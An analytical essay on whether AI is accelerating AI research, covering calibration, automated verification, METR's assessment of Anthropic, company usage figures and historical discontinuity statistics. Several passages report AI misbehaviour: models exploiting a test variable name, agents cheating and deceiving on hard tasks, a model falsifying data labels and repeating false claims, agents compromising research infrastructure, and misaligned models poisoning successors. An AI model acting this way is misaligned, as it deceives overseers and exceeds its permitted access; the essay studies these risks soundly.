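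The results on confidence are probably the most important for automated research. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. They have improved less at distinguishing their successes from their failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which results to recheck. On the general-assistant tasks, the ability to distinguish successes from failures hasn't noticeably improved, and some of the most recent models were worse at it.

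None of these tasks involve AI research, and the models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT-6 Astra. Faulty tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original customer-service tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues excluded those tasks, the agents' calibration improved, because an agent that solves a task but is marked wrong because of an error in the answer key looks overconfident.

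### Selecting good results from unreliable agents

The best reply to this evidence is that a feedback loop depends more on reliable selection of results than on reliable agents. Research builds on the results that people or machines keep, so an agent that is usually wrong can still drive progress if something filters out its failures.

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on about 9% of them. That would be a poor record for an unsupervised employee. But according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. Once mathematicians have confirmed that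 the formal statement matches the intended theorem, they can rely on a checked proof without trusting the model that wrote it.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. That is only 0.4% of the total, but one day is little time to find mistakes. The roughly 400 manuscripts without proof code need expert readers, who check them far more slowly than the model can produce more.

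When a reliable automatic check catches an agent's failures, their main effect is to waste compute. If one attempt in eleven works, each success takes the compute of eleven attempts. In the growth equation from earlier, this reduces the effective research workforce by a constant factor. That slows progress but doesn't change λ and β, which determine whether progress accelerates. A steady failure rate can therefore delay an intelligence explosion but can't by itself prevent one.

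The conclusion is different if people have to do the checking, because the number of usable results can then grow no faster than the reviewers' capacity, however many agents the company runs. The equation's explosive growth depends on the assumption that doubling software quality doubles the effective workforce, and that would no longer hold.

### How much of AI research has a cheap check

Chan and colleagues think that AI research suits automatic selection, because agents can quickly test a change and keep whatever speeds up their own progress. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) partly supports them. METR found that agents complete projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, as in optimising code or rebuilding an existing program, but that agents are significantly weaker when the work requires strategic judgment.

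An experiment is a weaker check than a proof, because its result can be a fluke. Suppose agents test 1,000 useless changes, each with a 1% chance of looking like an improvement by luck. About ten will pass. Repeating the experiment for those ten, with fresh random numbers, will probably eliminate them all, because the flukes are independent. Repetition doesn't help if the test itself has a fault, because every run has the same fault.

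OpenAI describes two such cases among biology tests it has retired. In one, a model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many did. Some interim versions of the model inferred that only one did, because a variable name in the test environment included "single_true". In the other, AI models designed DNA sequences and a second program predicted how well the sequences would work. OpenAI worried that better scores would increasingly reflect skill at copying that program's mistakes. METR also found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, and routinely resorted to deception or overreach on hard tasks.

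Developers can often fix a faulty test once they have found the fault. Decisions that have no quick, low-compute test are a harder problem. Measuring the speed of a chip program takes minutes, and measuring the training efficiency of a small model takes hours. OpenAI's tests of AI self-improvement mostly use scores of this kind. Astra did well at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI cautions that this does not demonstrate an ability to design and run training at the largest scale. Most individual tasks in AI research probably have a quick, low-compute test, but many of the decisions that commit the most compute don't.

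### Passing a flaw to the next model

A flaw that escapes the checks could pass from one model to its successor. Even if the successor isn't trained on the earlier model's output, an agent could accidentally introduce a bug into the training code, mislabel data or approve a bad experiment. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from its developers', could "poison" its successors on purpose.

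The GPT-6 Astra card reports tests for deliberate tampering. In a simulated research task run by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. Apollo doesn't treat the low rates as substantial evidence of improvement, partly because at the highest reasoning setting Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in about half of the samples. The UK's AI Security Institute found no sabotage in its own simulations of AI safety research.

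Even rare flaws could accumulate over many generations. If each new model had a 5% chance of acquiring a flaw that nobody noticed, there would be a 40% chance of at least one such flaw after ten generations. Flaws that make a model much less capable should show up in its benchmark scores, and developers would probably fix them or discard the model. A flaw in something that no benchmark measures, such as honesty in unusual situations, could last much longer. Inherited flaws therefore seem more likely to make fast-improving systems untrustworthy than to stop them improving.

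A faster loop would leave less time to find mistakes. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and corrected the model's health scores on 22 September, after discovering that it had set up the evaluation wrongly. A 19-day delay does little harm when a new model takes months to build. In the accelerating example based on Chan and colleagues' equation, however, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks. A company moving at that speed would have to either wait for its checks or build the next system on results it hadn't finished checking.

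## Evidence from inside the AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI track how their own researchers use AI, and in 2026 both published some of the results. Their records cover real work on the most advanced models, while controlled tests can only imitate that work. But most of these records measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent use, and outsiders see only the figures the companies choose to publish.

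### What the companies count

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. That figure counts lines that entered production, and company leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Neither figure measures time saved, because an engineer could spend as long directing and checking Claude as it would have taken to type the code.

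Anthropic also says that the share of work completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. That is closer to a measure of automation, but it still implies a fairly small speed-up. If this supervised work had previously taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, people would finish all their work about 1.35 times as fast.

Anthropic also measures how well Claude does the work. It has one copy of Claude judge whether another did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended coding tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude's grading of its own work and changes in the mix of tasks could distort this figure, but neither easily explains such a large rise. In a separate test, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times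 as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it does not represent a real-world gain in training speed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change over a shorter period. At the start of the year, the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The top tenth were using more than $7,000 worth a day. Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the people in the research organisation worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

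An agent-workday measures running time, so an agent that spends all day on a failed approach counts as much as one that succeeds. OpenAI found that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its researchers also had much more compute by then.

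OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise by less than these counts. It says it has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Why eight times the code need not mean eight times the research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has analysed how large the gain in research could be.

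Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and every project needs 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work, such as choosing the question and interpreting the results. The researcher finishes one project a week. If AI writes the code instantly, all 40 hours can go to the other work, so the researcher finishes two projects a week and produces twice as much code. Kwa argues more generally that when the other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase even the amount of code only up to a limit. In this example the limit is twice as much code, and it would be eight times as much only if coding had taken seven-eighths of the researcher's time.

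Anthropic's eightfold increase therefore suggests that people are writing more code for each piece of finished research. Some of that code is valuable. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Other code is probably worth less. One commenter on Kwa's post says they can test more product ideas than before but find good ones about as often.

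A less strict assumption is that extra code can partly make up for less of the other work, as in the Cobb-Douglas formula that economists use for labour and compute. Under this formula, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times as much research if coding and other work contribute equally, 1.5 times as much if coding contributes a fifth, and 5.3 times as much if it contributes four-fifths. The code figure is compatible with all three results. Kwa presents the analysis's assumptions as a personal opinion that others at METR dispute, and says Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

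Anthropic has also polled its staff. The fourfold gain that earlier estimates of the loop's strength relied on was the median answer from 130 research employees in March 2026, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. By October, staff who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls put their own speed-up at 12 times on average, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. Even if people do their own tasks 12 times as fast, their experiments still have to wait for training runs to finish.

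### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had access from 12 August to 29 October and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

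The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares the pace of improvement since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

| METR's estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
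| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, using all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made progress in one year that would previously have taken nearly two. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also requires an assumption about how the difficulty of its tasks is distributed. When a new model solves a few more hard tasks, how much its score rises depends on how much harder those tasks are than the ones older models could solve. According to Brinsa, changing this assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. More data of the same kind may not help much, because Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on a growing number of the benchmarks.

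METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Analyses of Anthropic's models alone may understate those models' earlier scores, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The benchmark evidence by itself therefore supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its precise size. Most of the METR team settled on a doubling after also seeing non-public evidence.

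The unreleased models help distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting rise in the growth rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. METR dated each internal model by when most Anthropic employees could use it and placed it on the same timeline as the public ones. The newer internal models continue the faster trend, which makes a one-time jump less likely. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

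*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders cannot examine what would otherwise be one of the assessment's most important findings. It also redacted key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. In total, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

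Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the points that matter most, and there is some reason to do so. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who expected little and then reported a doubling were probably not looking for one. Still, the interviews and internal forecasts all come from employees of one company, who may share its blind spots.

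### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Larger training runs raise benchmark scores, but they can't make scores rise faster than before if their size keeps growing at the old rate. Suppose the index had been rising by 15 points a year and then rose 1.9 times as fast, gaining an extra 13.5 points in a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. To supply the extra points, Anthropic's training runs would have had to end the year eight times as large as the old trend implied. METR had Anthropic's figures for each type of training and would probably have noticed a gap that large.

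With training compute ruled out, several other possible causes remain. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI as the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

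The strongest challenge to the 80% figure concerns the compute that researchers use for experiments rather than final training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips as well. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles research compute, the pace doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the rise on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 0.55 gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

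An acceleration that depends on buying more chips is not self-sustaining, because chips are an outside input. On Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour while research compute stays fixed makes progress only 1.46 times as fast. A company deciding how much to spend on AI could still reasonably attribute the extra chips to AI, since AI made them worth buying.

The same formula provides a rough check on the staff polls. With research compute fixed, a fourfold gain in labour makes progress 2.1 times as fast, and a twelvefold gain makes it 3.9 times as fast. The first result is close to METR's estimate, which is mildly encouraging, but the exponents are guesses and research compute did not stay fixed. The second result suggests that the October polls were too high, or that much of what people now do faster contributes little to better models.

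### Risk reports and the safety threshold

Anthropic publishes risk reports that include a section on automated research, and METR has reviewed two of them. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic's staff survey had a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that could influence the answers, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

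Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, but of less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the overall speed-up was plausibly above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

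METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of mid-July. In May, METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the evidence for it. This time METR had better access and doubted part of the conclusion, because it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

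In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed a related threshold in its safety policy, for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's account, Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if automated research is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, and relied on the public version.

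That conclusion depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with progress over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. A comparison with the fastest sustained rate, as the policy requires, could give a smaller speed-up. But AI was already helping towards the end of that period, so a baseline without AI might be slower and the true speed-up larger.

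Anthropic said in its stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. The statement means that the company expects AI's contribution to grow and was willing to say so in a document investors would rely on, but it doesn't confirm that AI has already doubled the pace.

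### Commercial interests

When Anthropic published its figures on Claude's share of the coding in June 2026, the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public, as Fortune (2026) reported. Evidence that Claude speeds up Anthropic's research could make those shares more attractive, and also advertises Claude to other companies that employ programmers. OpenAI also sells coding agents and has a similar interest.

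A listing also gives a company reasons for caution, because investors can sue over misleading statements. In August, Anthropic also had some reason to report a low number, since a twofold speed-up would have raised the question of whether it had reached its own safety threshold. It's therefore hard to tell which way commercial interests bias the published figures. The difference between the private and public reports suggests that the August figure was, if anything, too low.

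METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude for the analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question.

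### The work that people still do

At both companies, people choose the research directions and decide which results to believe. At OpenAI, they also decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI classified its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal part. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because planning takes few words. A decision to cancel a project might take one sentence, while the project's code runs to thousands of lines.

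Anthropic has tried to measure judgment more directly. It found 129 moments in research sessions from early 2026 when a researcher took a detour that turned out badly. For each one, it showed Claude models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's answer with the researcher's choice. It judged the model's answer better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

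The test favours Claude because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Neither set is a random sample of research decisions, so the results don't show how often Claude would choose better than a researcher in an ordinary week. But they suggest that Claude is getting better at the kind of judgment that the agents lacked in the tests of whole research projects.

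Agents are also changing how researchers handle failures. Several OpenAI teams used to hold sessions to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions. People still have to deal with serious failures. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and shut down a service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while staff strengthened security.

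In a further restriction in August, OpenAI limited work on Astra, its most advanced model at the time, to more secure environments. The chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the fall. A problem with one model may therefore delay that model without reducing total research much, although research on older models is presumably worth less.

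METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life". Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data. On that trend, Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Extrapolations like this assume that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over. Choosing research directions and judging results have been among the slowest tasks to automate, so the last of the work could easily take longer than the trend suggests.

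Anthropic argues that research can keep accelerating even if Claude never develops good judgment, because progress comes mostly from many small improvements and rarely from a brilliant idea. This argument supports a large speed-up, but by Amdahl's law the work left to people still limits it, unless AI keeps reducing that work or makes people faster at it.

### Why a doubled pace may not compound

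Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR's data can't yet show whether the acceleration is compounding, because they show only one change in pace, which could also be a one-off rise in the growth rate.

Part of the change may also be a one-time effect of adoption, since researchers who went from occasional to daily use of agents in 2026 can't make that switch again. Better models could bring further gains, but one faster year doesn't show that those gains will be large enough for the loop to sustain itself. Anthropic's hiring and its growing supply of research compute also contributed an unknown amount, and neither is free or automatic.

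A second assessment with the same method would be more informative than a more precise estimate of the first doubling. If the pace rose to about four times the old rate while staff and research compute grew no faster than before, that would be strong evidence of compounding. If it stayed at about twice the old rate, the result would better fit a one-off rise in the growth rate. Anthropic could make the comparison much easier to interpret by publishing its yearly growth in research staff and research compute, even if it kept the details of its algorithms secret.

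## Trends in capability and discovery: is there a break?

METR's 1.9-fold figure for Anthropic measures a single change of pace at one company. Longer records of the whole industry and of fields where AI now makes discoveries are more likely to show whether progress jumped once, moved to a faster pace or is still speeding up.

### Telling a jump from an acceleration

Suppose a capability index has been rising by 14 points a year and then something changes. The table shows how far the index would be above its old trend.

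| What changed | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 7 points | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The pace doubles and stays there | 3.5 | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| The pace keeps rising, to 42 points a year after one year and 70 after two | 0.9 | 3.5 | 14 | 56 |

If the earlier trend was clear, researchers can detect a jump from a single model, but they need later models to tell whether it was isolated. Measuring a new pace takes longer. If each score is typically off by 2 points and a record-setting model appears every two months, researchers can estimate the pace to within about 10 points a year after six months, and to within about 4 after a full year. A doubling from 14 to 28 points a year would be barely detectable after six months and clear after a year. To establish that the pace is still rising, researchers have to see it change at least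 twice, which would take about two years for a rise as steep as the one in the table and longer for a gentler one.

### How rare large jumps have been

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group expanded until 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it arrived:

size of jump in years = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

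If a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining 2 units a year, and now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in five years. That is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation.

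*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities, among them the first Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons. The paper puts the average rate of such discontinuities at about 0.1% per trend per year, and the rate for technologies in general is probably lower. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate. The image-recognition result is weak evidence because the earlier trend covered only two years.

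Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The first nonstop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a jump in AI capability would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

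### The break of 2024

AI capability changed pace in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a break in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight curves to each, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

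A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch tested the curves on scores it had not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early scores and measured the forecast error, mainly over the following six months. Then it added the next score and repeated the test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best forecasts for those three came from two separate straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards forecast almost as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact growth rate. The results favour a one-off rise in pace but don't exclude continuing acceleration.

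On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecast. Models taking that benchmark get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in training. The benchmark also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers have trained models hardest, so the acceleration may be narrower than it looks.

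Later data also fit a one-off rise in the rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that since September 2024 the best score on its index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The estimated date and size of the rise depend on the method. In an earlier analysis that allowed one break, Epoch AI dated it to April 2024 and estimated the acceleration at 90%.

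This break is poor evidence for a feedback loop, because coding agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026) that Anthropic's later acceleration may have had the same cause as this break. On this account, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in late 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, but the industry as a whole did not speed up twice. Anthropic could have started large-scale training of reasoning models later than OpenAI did.

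The argument explains why two similar breaks came a year apart. But it still needs to explain why Anthropic's pace rose only in late 2025, although the company had released a reasoning model in February of that year. It also doesn't address the non-public evidence behind METR's judgment that AI caused most of the recent speed-up. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should now level off, whereas a strengthening feedback loop would keep raising it.

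### From seven months to about three

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, reports that on METR's revised test suite, horizons doubled about every four months across models from 2024 and 2025, and about every three months for the 2025 models alone. Doubling every three months amounts to 16-fold growth a year.

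These estimates are based on few models and only on software tasks. The post predicts that the faster pace will be temporary, because companies were rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning and could not do so for long. Commenters on the post noticed that horizons at 80% success seemed to have returned to their earlier, slower trend after OpenAI's o3 model of April 2025. If growth sped up only in the 50% horizon, part of the acceleration may be measurement noise, as some METR staff suspected. Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark's design can't support the conclusions people draw from it.

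The newest models exceed what METR can measure, so forecasters estimate their horizons from scores on other benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such estimates with data from real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the observed horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Real work is messier than a benchmark, so a large gap is unsurprising and doesn't by itself mean the trend is wrong. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's observed horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. That is a more serious problem for anyone who uses the three-month doubling time to forecast when AI will take over research, although four months is a short period.

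### The record score of November 2026

The latest record on the Epoch Capabilities Index was a notable advance, but a small one by historical standards. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November. GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record of 169 since early September.

At 14 points a year, a gain of 5 points would take a little over four months, but this one took just over two. By AI Impacts' formula, the new score therefore arrived about two months early, while even a moderate discontinuity requires ten years. Fable 5.2 would have had to score about 312 to qualify.

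A ten-year threshold may be unreasonable for a trend that is only two years old, but even a one-year discontinuity would have required a score of about 186. Fable 5.2's lead is larger when measured from the whole trend instead of the last record, but the conclusion is the same. A line that starts at the score of o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, and rises by 14 points a year reaches about 167 in November 2026, which puts Fable 5.2 about six months ahead of the trend.

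Fable 5.2's two-month lead over the expected date is also within the uncertainty of the scores. Epoch first gave GPT-6 Astra 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and later revised it to 169. That revision equals more than two and a half months of progress, which is larger than Fable 5.2's lead. Bogaart and colleagues call Fable 5.2's score "just one data point". OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, which makes a fluke less likely, but several more records would be needed to show that the pace has changed.

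### A break on one scale can vanish on another

An example from AI Impacts' study shows how much the size of a break depends on the trend used for comparison. The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The hyperbola was closer to the actual growth in warship size, and would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Shipbuilders took about forty years to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

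Capability indices are also hard to interpret because their units are arbitrary, so stretching the scale can make steady progress look like acceleration. But smooth stretching can't easily hide a sharp bend, so a break that appears on several separately built scales at about the same time is more credible. The 2024 break meets that test reasonably well. A gradual acceleration would be much harder to confirm by comparing scales.

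Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the index. When outsiders converted the result to Epoch's scale, the model was roughly on trend. Todd's best guess is that the results differ because Anthropic's version includes more coding and agent tasks, which are arguably more relevant to automated research. Todd considers chance or an unusually large training run a more likely explanation for the apparent speedup than a feedback loop.

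Similarly, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, three points below the older Claude Fable 5.1. The software index had no new record in September.

Time horizons aren't a simple measure of capability either. If an agent became as dependable on long tasks as on short ones, its horizon could become infinite while its abilities stayed finite. Todd notes that many people expect horizons to grow superexponentially because an agent that can plan and correct its errors over weeks might also do so over months. One reader objects that a junior developer who handles multi-week tasks well isn't necessarily ready to lead a project lasting years. Either way, an upward bend in the time-horizon trend would not show that AI research itself was speeding up.

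Money is a more useful unit for measuring progress than an index. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, faster than the cost of electricity, computing or DNA sequencing ever fell. This is very fast progress, but the figure is an average rate, so it can't show whether progress is accelerating. It also measures only the cost of what AI could already do.

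### Discoveries in three fields

Counting discoveries avoids some of the problems with benchmarks. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithm design, and looked for a change of slope around January 2026.

| Record | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
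| Vulnerabilities in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| New combinatorics papers posted online | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Solutions to Ben Green's 100 open problems in mathematics | Just under 2 a year | 3, one of them partial |
| Playing strength of Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 rating points a year | No sign of acceleration |

The discovery of security flaws has clearly accelerated, although the counts overstate the practical effect. Counts of serious flaws generally rose less than counts of minor ones. The security firm VulnCheck found that recorded vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited rose by 10%. Exploitation can lag discovery by months or years, so the gap could narrow.

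The evidence for mathematics was weaker. The number of papers is a poor measure of their value, and *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers did not seem to contain more results than before. Cunningham and Rush therefore also checked old lists of open problems. They found that AI had contributed to solving three of the listed problems in 2026. One of the solutions was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Stephen Smale had included in his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

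Algorithms matter most for the feedback loop, and none of the seven algorithm records showed a clear acceleration. One is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. AI was credited with five contributions, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. Cunningham and Rush found the result puzzling because AI systems had already improved on the best known solutions to several individual optimisation problems.

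They suggest that people may have spent much more on AI for finding vulnerabilities, or that AI may be better suited to some fields than others. AI companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret. Anthropic, for example, limits how much the public Claude Fable 5 helps develop frontier language models, so a public contest could miss progress made inside the company. These explanations have very different implications. If spending is the reason, algorithms could catch up as soon as someone spends more.

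### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

The evidence from mathematics became much stronger soon after the note appeared. In September, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems chosen in 2000, and people had solved only one of the others. OpenAI's manuscripts on 372 problems followed in October.

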